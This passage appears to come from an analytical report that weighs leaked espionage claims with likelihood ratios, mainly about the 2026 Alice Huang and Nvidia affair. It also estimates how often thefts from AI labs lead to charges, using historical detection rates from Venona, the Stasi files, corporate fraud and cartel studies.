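4. What does the source gain? Officials leak to win policy arguments or embarrass rivals, and sometimes because they are alarmed. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it means the claim might have appeared even if the evidence was thin.
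5. What does the denial cover? A company that denies losing secrets hasn't denied that a spy approached its staff. And if a government would deny espionage whether or not it was guilty, its denial is no evidence either way.
6. What has anyone confirmed since? An embarrassing detail that turns out to be true can make a whole story seem true, so it's worth checking which part of the story it supports.

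### Turning the answers into a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. To use it, a reader expresses their initial belief as odds and multiplies:

odds after the report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a newspaper reports, citing an unnamed official, that a foreign state has stolen the model weights of the fictional lab Northlight. A reader thinks there was a 30 per cent chance of seeing such a story if the theft took place and a 6 per cent chance if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 5. If the reader previously put the chance of a theft at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 4, a probability of about 56 per cent.

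Two more newspapers then run the story. If each had found its own evidence of the same quality, the reader could multiply the odds by 5 for each one. If both simply repeated the first newspaper, they would have printed the story whether or not it was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds don't change.

| Newspapers with the story | Chance of a theft if they are independent | Chance of a theft if they share one source |
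|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 86% | 56% |
| 3 | 97% | 56% |

A reader who confuses the two situations ends up almost certain on the strength of one unnamed official.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. The second newspaper might find another official who has read the same memo as the first. This makes it less likely that the first official invented or misremembered the memo. But the officials can only establish what is in the memo, and the memo could be wrong. Suppose analysts are eight times as likely to write such a memo after a real theft as when there was none. Then even a hundred officials who confirm its wording can't raise the combined ratio above 8, which would raise the reader's estimate of the probability of a theft from 20 to 67 per cent.

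Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for leaks about espionage, so any figures are judgements. A ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for an unnamed official who makes a general claim and has something to gain. A claim might justify a ratio of 10 if it includes specific dates, comes from several people with clearly separate access, and draws a denial that avoids the main point. Higher ratios usually require something outsiders can test, such as a document, a log or a device.

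### What officials alleged about the Nvidia affair

Nvidia is the leading designer of chips for training AI. In October and November 2026, the New York Times published claims by anonymous officials about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who is not related to him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors have not charged her, and several news organisations have tried and failed to reach her.

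The claim about her changed from one story to the next. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) quotes the newspaper's 29 October report that US officials "had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset" who was passing information to China. An asset is someone who helps an intelligence service without being on its staff. By 6 November the newspaper was calling her a spy for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, according to Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026). Mollman's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (2026) summarises a further allegation, that the ministry had recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang.

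The later claims were narrower. In a 22 November article, republished by The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), sources described contact between Huang and a ministry officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. Intelligence officials briefed congressional aides that week and said they still did not fully understand her role, according to Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026).

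The sources knew about American intelligence reports, and at least some of the intelligence came from electronic surveillance of Alice Huang. Surveillance is good evidence that two people were in contact, but often much weaker evidence of why. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the CIA's analysts attribute the contact to Chinese law, which requires citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. If they are right, she may have been answering questions that she couldn't safely refuse to answer.

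### How many sources there were

Much of the early coverage came from the New York Times. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) shows how a claim can be stated with more certainty as others repeat it. In that headline, "reportedly" applies only to the recruitment, and "spy" is presented as fact.

Reuters did its own reporting, speaking to five anonymous people, two of whom had been briefed on the intelligence. They confirmed that the intelligence reports exist and that senior officials agree on the underlying facts, which makes the alleged contact considerably more credible. But Reuters and the New York Times were describing the same intelligence, so their stories are not two independent pieces of evidence that she was an asset.

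Officials disagree about what the intelligence means. In a classified memo, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset. According to Reuters, the FBI has assessed that the intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset. The CIA reportedly sees no clear sign that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but hasn't ruled out that new evidence will emerge.

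The doubts can also be double-counted. *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presents the FBI and CIA assessments in nearly the same words Reuters used a week earlier, but without naming a source. A reader might easily mistake it for separate confirmation.

Both camps had possible motives. Officials told the New York Times that advisers had twice warned President Trump about Alice Huang's links to the ministry and that he had played down the concern. Anyone frustrated by his response had a reason to leak. Trump also wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia, so officials he could dismiss had a reason to favour a reading of the intelligence that allowed Huang's return.

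### What Jensen Huang admitted, and what others deny

Claims from classified and anonymous sources may reveal espionage that never reaches court, but readers usually can't check them. A public indictment, such as the one that charged Linwei Ding in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets from Google, makes specific allegations that the defence can contest. An anonymous official who calls espionage widespread may give no number of cases, time period or definition of espionage. Such a statement can support the view that prosecutions undercount espionage, but it can't show by how much. Several news reports may also rely on the same official, so they should count as separate evidence only if their sources are independent.

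These admissions show that the officials were right about the relationship, which suggests they had seen real intelligence. But the admissions are only weak evidence that she worked for the ministry, because an affair with someone with no link to it would have led to much the same admissions.

The denials cover different things. Nvidia's board said on 8 November, according to Mollman, that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. That statement covers what the board knew and leaves open whether she was an asset. Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had ever given her sensitive information. He could be truthful and still not know whether she had looked at his devices, though there is no public evidence that she did.

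China's denial is the broadest. The New Indian Express's *AI and spies* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called the allegations "entirely baseless vilification and smearing". China would probably have said this whether or not they were true, so the denial's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Singapore's home affairs ministry has said that Alice Huang "was not investigated for espionage" there. Investigators who didn't look for espionage can't have ruled it out, although the statement is sometimes presented as a point in her favour.

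### What happened in December

On 5 December an interviewer publicly asked John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, about Alice Huang's alleged links to the ministry. Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026) reports his reply that "any Chinese national is subject to Chinese law" and must share information with the government. The New York Times took his remarks as broad confirmation of the links. Political Wire's headline, *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026), went further, and Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, dismissed the remaining doubts.

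But Ratcliffe's answer applies to every Chinese citizen, so it can't help identify which ones work for the ministry. Another of his remarks is better evidence. According to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026), he said that the CIA had identified national security concerns related to her and had passed the case to domestic law enforcement. He did not say that anyone had concluded that she was a spy. The next day Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said, "I don't even know that she is a spy."

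Also on 6 December, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reported a new FBI inquiry into whether she broke either of two laws that require people who act for foreign interests to register or notify the government. Reuters carried the news, which Dunya News published as *FBI investigating Alice Huang for foreign agent violations, CBS News reports* (2026), but Reuters credited CBS, so there is still only one original report. An open investigation also does not establish that she broke either law.

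Two days later prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the charges don't accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of direct involvement. Alice Huang is not one of the three defendants. If prosecutors prove the charges, that will show the officials were right to worry about Megaspeed's chips, but it won't show whether she spied on Nvidia.

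### Four claims and four ratios

The table gives a rough likelihood ratio for each main allegation, based on everything public by 8 December. A ratio measures only how far the evidence should move someone's opinion, not the probability that the allegation is true.

| Allegation about Alice Huang | Likelihood ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| She was in contact with an officer of the ministry | About 10 | Officials who disagree about her role reportedly agree on the facts |
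| She was an asset of the ministry | About 2 | Officials with the same intelligence reach different conclusions |
| The ministry told her to begin the affair | 1 or slightly less | Officials reportedly told congressional staff that they had no evidence of this |
| She passed Nvidia's secrets to China | About 1 | She may have had an opportunity, but no evidence of a transfer is public |

The ratio for "asset" is low because the officials could have disagreed whether or not she is one. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such a split over someone who is an asset, and a 15 per cent chance over someone who only answers the ministry's questions when she has to. The ratio is then 2. A reader who thought the FBI's doubts were more independent of the White House might reasonably put the ratio at 1 or below.

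Suppose someone treats the New York Times stories of 29 October and 6 November, the articles in Engadget and Slashdot, and the headline about Ratcliffe as five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 32, which would turn initial odds of 1 to 4 into 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 per cent. A single ratio of 2 would give 33 per cent.

### What the affair adds to a count of lab thefts

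The affair adds nothing to the strict, middle or broad count. Nvidia is a chip maker rather than an AI lab, prosecutors have charged nobody with stealing its secrets, and the charges of 8 December concern smuggling.

The report about Alice Huang is more useful as evidence of what can happen to intelligence cases before they reach a court. According to the officials, the contact with the ministry began in spring 2025, but the public learned of it only through a leak about a year and a half later, in late October 2026. Nobody in the administration gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, which officials sometimes use to warn a person whom a foreign service may be targeting. Bloomberg's sources place Alice Huang in Beijing, according to Inquisitr, so an American court may never hear the case even if prosecutors charge her. The FBI is reportedly considering laws other than the trade secret statutes,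 so a list of cases built by searching for those statutes would omit hers.

This case fits the idea that p, the probability that a theft leads to a public charge, is very low when a foreign state is involved. But it is a single, unusual case, because officials and reporters have a strong interest in a chief executive's private life. Similar intelligence about an ordinary engineer at a lab would be much less likely to leak, so the small number of such stories doesn't show that such intelligence is rare.

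The case also makes it harder to assume that classified files are full of proven thefts. Political Wire's *Top Intel Dem Unsure if Alice Huang Is a Chinese Spy* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was still undecided after a classified briefing. If officials with access to the intelligence can't agree on whether this was espionage, a count of secret cases would be nearly as disputable as a count of public ones.

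### Gladstone AI on security at the labs

Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, has published two reports that people often cite as evidence of espionage. The State Department commissioned the first, *Defense in Depth* (2024), but did not endorse its contents. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including staff at the leading labs, and reported that many technical staff privately thought their lab's security was too weak to resist a sophisticated attacker. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concluded that American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese sabotage and theft. A former OpenAI researcher described ways to steal the company's models, including one that had reportedly stayed open for months after someone flagged it internally. OpenAI responded that the claims appeared to be outdated.

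Gladstone published its reasoning at length, but most of its informants are anonymous, and it removed sensitive details from the public version of the 2025 report. Lab employees are well placed to know about weak security, and the general picture would be wrong only if many of them were mistaken. Gladstone also works in AI security and recommends more government involvement in it, so it has some interest in reaching an alarming conclusion. A ratio of 5 for "security at the labs was poor" seems fair.

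The interviews are only weak evidence that anyone actually stole the weights, with a ratio slightly above 1, because employees would complain about weak security whether or not anyone had exploited it. They are more relevant to p. A lab that can't keep out a skilled intruder probably can't be relied on to notice one either, so thefts by such intruders would seldom lead to charges.

### A student newspaper and a spy agency's advisory

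In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*. It described a man who called himself Charles Chen, had no apparent connection with the university and contacted students on social media. He encouraged one of them, who was researching China, to visit Beijing and move their conversation to the Chinese app WeChat. Experts the newspaper consulted thought he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security. Relying largely on anonymous students and academics, the newspaper also alleged a much wider effort to collect research at Stanford, including research on AI.

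The student's account is first-hand, and investigators could check it against messages and account records. It is fairly good evidence that someone made a suspicious approach, but weaker evidence of who employed him. The anonymous interviews about the wider effort are weaker still, because people on one campus hear the same stories from one another. None of this affects the count, since Stanford is not an AI lab and the approach did not involve theft.

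The advisory on distillation that three US security agencies issued in September 2026 has more official weight. It named six Chinese companies, and China denies the allegations. Most of the records that could settle the matter are the American labs' customer logs, which outsiders can't examine. The agencies may well have relied on those logs, in which case the advisory and Anthropic's earlier report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts partly share a source. The documents that Reuters examined in November are more valuable as confirmation because they came from the Chinese side.

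Together, these sources make large-scale distillation quite likely, perhaps with a ratio of 10 or more. They don't add to a count of thefts that excludes distillation. The advisory's success on one subject also doesn't make an unrelated claim about stolen weights much more credible, because the agencies would have needed different evidence for that claim.

### What became of two older claims

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a declassified version of its report on Chinese espionage. The Cox Report accused China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads and using it to develop its own warheads. The committee's members, from both parties, had approved the report unanimously after seeing classified evidence.

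The intelligence agencies made their own assessment that spring, and a panel of outside experts reviewed it. They agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. But they could not determine how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from published material, contact with foreign scientists and its own research. In December 1999 scholars at Stanford criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and conclusions that went beyond its evidence. Some theft had taken place, but the committee had been too confident about its extent and effects.

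Part of the evidence also came from a doubtful source. An informant had approached the CIA unasked and handed over the Chinese documents that set off the search for a spy at Los Alamos. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him. Its analysts still thought the documents contained real American secrets, but China had chosen what they saw, and nobody could be sure why.

The other claim, which has held up less well, comes from *The Big Hack*, an article Bloomberg Businessweek published in October 2018. It alleged that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny spying chips on circuit boards made for the server company Super Micro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 people, most of them anonymous, who confirmed various parts of the story.

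Those 17 people confirmed different parts of the story, and some may have been passing on what they had heard from others, so their accounts can't be treated as 17 independent confirmations of the whole story. If they could, and each had a ratio of only 2, the combined ratio would be 2^17, or about 131,000, which is enough to overcome almost any doubt. One of the few named experts, Joe Fitzpatrick, later said he was uneasy because the story closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporters.

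Apple's and Amazon's denials were also unusually specific. The companies rejected particular events in Bloomberg's story, including the discovery of the chips, when a vague statement would have been safer if they had something to hide. Listed companies can face legal action for misleading investors, so these denials deserve more weight than a foreign ministry's. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. An investigation firm tested Super Micro's boards and found no malicious hardware, though Super Micro had hired the firm. Bloomberg has stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, with additional sources, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

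Two claims are too few to estimate an error rate, and they are not typical, because outsiders mostly re-examine claims that were important and disputed from the start. Still, the Cox Report shows that a claim can be right about a theft but wrong about its scale, which matters most when estimating espionage against AI labs.

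## Detection rates from places where hidden cases were later counted

Nobody can measure p, the probability that a theft from an AI lab leads to a public charge, without knowing how many thefts went unnoticed. In a few other fields, outsiders later obtained something close to a list of the hidden cases, or found a way to estimate how many there were. None of these fields closely resembles an AI lab, but their figures make some values of p more plausible than others.

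### Soviet spies in the Venona cables

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States reported to Moscow in coded telegrams, and the US Army kept copies. Soviet clerks used one-time pads, lists of random numbers that make a code unbreakable if each list is used only once, but their suppliers had made duplicates of some pads. Army codebreakers began work in 1943. By 1980, when the project, known as Venona, closed, they and their successors had translated about 3,000 messages, according to the National Security Agency's short history *Venona Story* (2019).

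Haynes and Klehr's history *Venona* counts 349 US citizens, immigrants and permanent residents whose covert ties to Soviet intelligence appear in the cables. Investigators identified fewer than half of them by name. A longer internal NSA history, also called *Venona*, gives a lower total, with about 145 identified Americans and a guess of 100 more behind unidentified codenames.

Very few of these people faced an espionage charge. Haynes and Klehr mention the prosecutions of Judith Coplon, Julius Rosenberg, David Greenglass, Jack Soble and Robert Soblen, and the British prosecution of Klaus Fuchs. Theoharis (2002), in *The Soviet Espionage Threat*, adds Harry Gold and Ethel Rosenberg. With Morton Sobell, who was tried with the Rosenbergs, and a few lesser figures, the American total is about ten.

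| Who counts as a spy | People | Share charged with espionage, if ten were |
|---|---|---|
| Americans the NSA history counts as identified | 145 | 7% |
| The same, plus its guess for unidentified codenames | 245 | 4% |
| Everyone on Haynes and Klehr's list | 349 | 3% |

Prosecutors charged some others with lesser crimes. William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside the codebreaking agency, went to prison only for refusing to testify to a grand jury. Including such cases might raise each share by half.

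### Why the named spies stayed out of court

Investigators struggled to identify these people, and only about one in fifteen of those they named was charged with espionage. Theodore Hall, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb, withstood questioning by the FBI. He was never charged because the only direct evidence against him was in the cables, which the government would not reveal. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, escaped to Moscow after another Soviet agent warned him.

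Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence who went to the FBI in 1945, was an unusually good witness. Theoharis reports that she named more than 150 federal employees as sources. The cables confirmed her account of two spy rings in Washington, but prosecutors never indicted any of the confirmed members. Benson and Warner (1996), in *Venona*, a volume of CIA and NSA documents, explain that FBI agents couldn't use their wiretaps in court and couldn't catch the suspects handing over secrets. By then the suspects had probably realised that someone had talked.

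Even the cables might not have been enough for a conviction. *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, a sceptical review of Haynes and Klehr's book in The Nation, quotes a 1956 memo in which Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, considered using them as evidence. He expected defence lawyers to object that the messages were hearsay. If a judge admitted them anyway, prosecutors would still have to prove whom each codename referred to, using fragments whose translation might later change.

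Most of the people investigators identified simply lost their access. Haynes and Klehr write that officials eased them out of the government or neutralised them in other ways. A lab today might similarly dismiss an engineer quietly.

### A codename is not always a working spy

The messages between the KGB's New York station and Moscow contain 543 codenames for people, of which the codebreakers and the FBI identified 221. According to the NSA's internal history, only 103 of those 221 were Americans secretly working for the KGB. Many of the rest were Soviet officers or public figures, such as President Roosevelt ("Kapitan"). If the same proportion held among the 322 unidentified names, they would include about 150 more Americans working for the KGB. The history's guess is lower, at 100, even though it covers other stations too, perhaps because most of the unidentified names appear three times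 or fewer and many probably belonged to Russians.

An officer could also report a recruitment he only hoped for, or describe an ordinary conversation as a secret meeting. The Nation argues that Haynes and Klehr padded their list with such people. One was Walter Bernstein, a journalist who appears in a single message because he had "promised to write a report on his trip." He said he never wrote one.

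Codenames can also lead investigators to the wrong person. "Antenna" was Julius Rosenberg, but the FBI at first thought the name referred to Joseph Weichbrod. Weichbrod was about the right age, lived in New York, had a Communist background, had attended the right college, had worked at the same army base and had a wife named Ethel.

These errors don't change the rate much, though they matter greatly to the people concerned. If a fifth of the names on Haynes and Klehr's list don't belong there, 279 people remain, and ten charges is still under 4 per cent of that number.

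Some spies could also be missing from the cables altogether. The NSA history estimates that the codebreakers read 49 per cent of the New York station's messages to Moscow from 1944, but only 2 per cent from 1942 and 4 per cent from 1945. Its author thinks the 1944 messages mention nearly all the KGB's New York agents. Coverage of Soviet military intelligence was much worse, so the true number of spies was probably higher and the share charged lower.

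### Would the rate be similar today?

Venona probably overstates p for a modern intelligence service, because the Americans were reading Soviet messages. According to Haynes and Klehr, the decrypts identified most of the Soviet spies whom American counterintelligence uncovered between 1948 and the mid-1950s. Without the decrypts, there might have been only two or three prosecutions instead of ten. All the Americans in the cables also lived within reach of American police for at least part of the time, while a hacker may never leave China.

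Some changes since then should make prosecution easier. Labs have logs of who opened which file, courts can now admit evidence from properly authorised wiretaps, and judges have a procedure for handling classified evidence. The wartime alliance with Moscow, which discouraged investigations for several years, has also ended. These changes help most when the thief is an employee in the United States and much less when an intruder works from abroad.

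Lists of known spies can't replace this kind of evidence, because they leave out spies who were never discovered. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 67 who began after 1989, a quarter were stopped before they could pass on any information. If another 100 people passed on secrets in that period without being noticed, the true share would be about 10 per cent.

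### West German informants in the Stasi files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, recruited thousands of informants in West Germany. When East Germany collapsed in 1989 and 1990, the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its paper files, but a copy of its card index reached the CIA and a database of incoming reports survived. As with Venona, investigators could then see much of what they had missed.

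Historians usually estimate that about 12,000 West Germans worked for the Stasi over four decades, of whom roughly 3,000 were still active at the end. After reunification, federal prosecutors investigated about 3,000 West Germans, and the courts convicted a few hundred. Published totals vary, but a round figure of 300 is about 10 per cent of the people investigated and 2.5 per cent of all the informants. The 2.5 per cent leaves out anyone convicted before 1989, so the share convicted at any time was somewhat higher.

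The 10 per cent is surprisingly low for a government that had captured its opponent's records. Some informants had died, the time limit for prosecuting ordinary spying was only five years, and the destroyed files often contained the best proof. The informants did not have a good legal defence, since, as Herbstritt (2017) points out, they had acted voluntarily and knew beyond doubt that they were breaking the law.

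The index has the same weakness as a list of codenames. A card could refer to an informant, but also to someone the Stasi hoped to recruit, someone it was watching, or someone whose address it used for post. Some of the 3,000 people investigated had presumably done nothing, so the courts convicted more than 10 per cent of the real spies.

For AI labs, the Stasi figures are most useful as evidence about the later stages of a case. They suggest that most spies would escape conviction even if investigators received a list of suspects from inside the foreign service. They are weaker evidence of how often a lab would notice a theft.

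The files also show how much a service can steal even when little of the theft reaches court. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the surviving database to compare the flow of informants' reports between 1970 and 1989 with the productivity of East and West German industries. They estimated that without the spying, the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points wider. Relatively few high-quality reports produced most of the gain. Counts of reports or convictions would therefore be poor measures of the damage.

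### Fraud that came out when an auditor collapsed

An insider who spies on an AI lab may resemble a dishonest executive more than a Soviet agent, since the insider and the executive both misuse access their employer gave them and leave records behind. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud normally stays hidden at large American companies.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms until 2002, when it collapsed after the scandal at the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had audited. Its other clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Regulators, investors and journalists were suspicious too, so frauds that had begun under Andersen became much more likely to come out, whether or not the company had done anything to attract attention.

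The inference is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose Andersen had 1,000 clients and other auditors had another 1,000 similar ones.

1. After the collapse, investigators expose fraud at 30 of Andersen's former clients but at only 10 of the other companies.
2. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least 30 of the other companies were committing it as well.
3. Only 10 of those 30 came to light, so the normal rate of detection is at most one third.

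This rate is an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. If the scrutiny found only 60 per cent of them, each group had 50 frauds and the normal detection rate was 20 per cent.

Dyck and his colleagues estimate a detection rate of about one third. They also estimate that around 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

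The study's weakest point is its assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups. Andersen had failed badly at Enron, so its other clients might have been unusually dishonest, in which case the study underestimates the normal detection rate. But Eisenberg and Macey had found in an earlier comparison that Andersen's large clients did not need to correct their accounts more often than large clients of other big auditors.

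Google did something similar on a small scale when it went back through its logs and found Linwei Ding's main uploads. A lab could estimate its own detection rate in much the same way by re-examining several years of old download logs for a random sample of former employees.

One third is probably too high for p, even among careless insiders. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and investors can make money by spotting false ones, while hardly anyone outside a lab can notice that its files have been copied. The study also counts a fraud as detected when it becomes known, even if prosecutors charge no one.

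### The yearly chance of catching a cartel

In a price-fixing cartel, competing companies secretly agree on what to charge. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) studied 184 cartels that US authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. They estimated that a cartel's chance of being caught in any one year was at most 13 to 17 per cent.

They worked this out from how long the cartels lasted. If the authorities catch 15 per cent of the surviving cartels every year, and nothing else ends them, the average cartel lasts about 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 years. So an average life of 6.7 years implies a 15 per cent chance of being caught each year.

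But cartels also break up by themselves, for instance because a member starts cheating. Suppose the authorities catch 5 per cent of cartels a year and another 10 per cent fall apart. Cartels then end at a combined rate of 15 per cent a year, and those that get caught have lasted 6.7 years on average, because many that would have been caught later dissolve first. A researcher who saw only the prosecuted cartels would calculate a detection rate of 15 per cent, three times the true rate, which is why Bryant and Eckard's figure is a maximum.

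The yearly rate is different from the chance of ever being caught. In the example with a yearly rate of 5 per cent, the authorities eventually catch one cartel in three (5 ÷ 15). If the rate really were 15 per cent, a cartel that ran for six years would have a 62 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.85^6).

Cartel detection rates are a poor guide to thefts from AI labs. A cartel has to keep meeting and keep charging high prices, so the authorities get a new chance to catch it every year, and any member can confess. An engineer may finish copying files in an afternoon. The cartel figures fit better when an intruder stays inside a network for years, or when an employee keeps supplying a foreign service. Charges can also take years to bring, as when Soviet cables from 1944 and 1945 led to arrests in 1949 and 1950.

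### Asking the victims

Surveys can reveal thefts that never reach the police. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, regularly surveys about 1,000 companies with at least ten employees. In its 2025 survey, 87 per cent said they had been affected by data theft, industrial espionage or sabotage in the previous twelve months. Of the affected companies, 46 per cent traced at least one attack to China, and the same share traced at least one to Russia.

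The question is broad enough to include laptop theft, ransomware and a spy copying a design, so the 87 per cent is not a rate of espionage. It has also covered companies that only presume they were affected. Respondents could name several countries, so the 46 per cent is neither China's share of all the attacks nor the share that were thefts by its government.

A survey of companies can overcount thefts because respondents sometimes guess. A manager who sees a rival's similar product may suspect theft when the rival developed it independently, and an attack through a server in China may have come from somewhere else. A survey can also undercount, since a company can't report a theft it never noticed. These errors don't reliably cancel out. Suppose spies steal secrets from 100 of 1,000 companies and 40 of the victims notice. If a tenth of the other 900 companies wrongly believe they were victims,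 the survey finds 130, which is 30 per cent too high even though it missed 60 of the 100 real victims.

Dividing prosecutions by the number of victims in such a survey would therefore produce a meaningless value of p. A survey of AI labs would be more useful if it covered only confirmed incidents and recorded whether the lab had reported each one. It would show how often labs leave known thefts unreported, though not how many thefts they miss.

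### The rates side by side

| Field | What the figure measures | Figure | Use for AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venona | American spies in the cables who faced an espionage charge | 3–7% | Fairly good for intelligence services, but probably too high |
| Stasi files | West Germans convicted, out of those investigated after reunification | About 10% | Later stages of a case only |
| Corporate fraud | Frauds that come to light in normal times | At most about 33% | Fairly good for whether anyone notices an insider |
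| Cartels | Chance of being caught in one year | At most 13–17% | Poor, except for thefts that continue for years |
| Bitkom survey | Companies affected by theft, espionage or sabotage | 87% | None for p |

The table has no measurement of p for thefts from AI labs, so choosing values requires judgement. Thefts by careless insiders and by intelligence services need separate values.

### Values for careless insiders

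For insiders, we can reduce the seven stages between a theft and a public charge to three questions: how often the lab recognises a serious theft, how often it goes to the authorities, and how often prosecutors then charge someone publicly.

| | Lab notices | Lab reports it | Prosecutors charge | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Middle | 33% | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| High | 60% | 70% | 70% | About 30% |

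For the chance that a theft is detected, the middle value is one third, taken from the fraud study. That study's figure is a maximum, but it seems a fair central guess because bulk copying leaves clearer traces than false accounts do. Nobody has measured how often labs report thefts, so the figure of 50 per cent is mainly a guess. For the chance that prosecutors bring charges, the low value is based on the assumption that AI cases are charged no more often than other intellectual property matters, of which US attorneys recently charged about 29 per cent. The middle value is double that rate, because prosecutors will probably give priority to AI secrets and a download log is strong evidence.

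The high value is right only if labs are good at spotting bulk copying and are usually willing to call the FBI. That may be true of the largest labs today, but it is harder to believe that it has been true of all labs over several years. The value could be far above 30 per cent only if labs and prosecutors rarely failed at any stage, and Google nearly missed the one theft on the list that has led to a conviction.

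### Values for intelligence services

| | p | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | Mostly hackers abroad, whom investigators rarely identify and can hardly ever arrest |
| Middle | 1% | A mixture of hackers and recruited employees, with no window into the service's messages |
| High | 5% | Mostly recruited employees in the United States, and luck comparable to Venona |

The high value is roughly the middle of the Venona range. The middle value starts from the lowest Venona share, 3 per cent, and assumes there would have been about a third as many prosecutions without the decrypts. It could be too low, because modern logs help investigators, or too high, because hackers can work from home. The low value, one in a thousand, has the least evidence behind it. None of these fields has a count of successful break-ins by foreign hackers to compare with charges, so the value is a guess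 about how much harder these hackers are to catch than Soviet agents who lived in New York or Washington.

The true values could lie outside these ranges, which are not confidence intervals. The ranges also don't cover every kind of thief. An employee who memorises a training method for her own start-up isn't working for an intelligence service, but she leaves so little evidence that her p is probably closer to a service's than to a careless insider's. All six values estimate the chance that a theft ever leads to a charge, so recent thefts will have produced fewer charges so far than these percentages imply.

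## Turning a few prosecutions into a range

If one theft in ten leads to a public charge (p = 0.1), three charges suggest about thirty thefts. But thirty thefts could also have led to one charge or six, so an estimate has to allow for chance as well as uncertainty about p. A standard statistical model can show how much each widens the range.

### Why charges alone can't settle the total

Suppose thefts from AI labs happen independently of one another and at a steady rate. The number in any five years then varies around some mean, M, and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of counts of rare, independent events. If each theft leads to a public charge with probability p, the number of charges also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean pM. The chance of exactly k charges is

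P(k) = e^(−pM) × (pM)^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

In this formula, p and M appear only as a product. Six thefts with p at 50 per cent, 30 with p at 10 per cent, and 300 with p at 1 per cent all give a mean of three charges and a 22 per cent chance of exactly three. A longer list of charges would allow a more precise estimate of the product, but not separate estimates of p and M. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) apply the same model to injuries in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, and point out that without further assumptions, complete reporting (p = 1) always fits the data.

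Other fields get p from a separate source. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) estimates how many people in Brazil had tuberculosis, starting from World Health Organization estimates that the country's reporting system caught 84 to 91 per cent of cases in each of three years. An error within that range hardly changes the total. For AI labs, the values of p borrowed from other fields run from 0.1 per cent to about 30 per cent, a roughly 300-fold difference.

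Real thefts are not fully independent. Hackers who break into a supplier may reach four labs in a week, and one investigation can lead to several charges. This clustering makes counts vary more than they do in the model, so the ranges below are probably too narrow.

### Three charges

The list of public cases contains three criminal cases if we include both the Google files that allegedly went to Iran and the alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI. Including the OpenAI case means that M covers attempts as well as thefts. A judge has set the trial in that case for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), but the verdict won't affect a count of charges.

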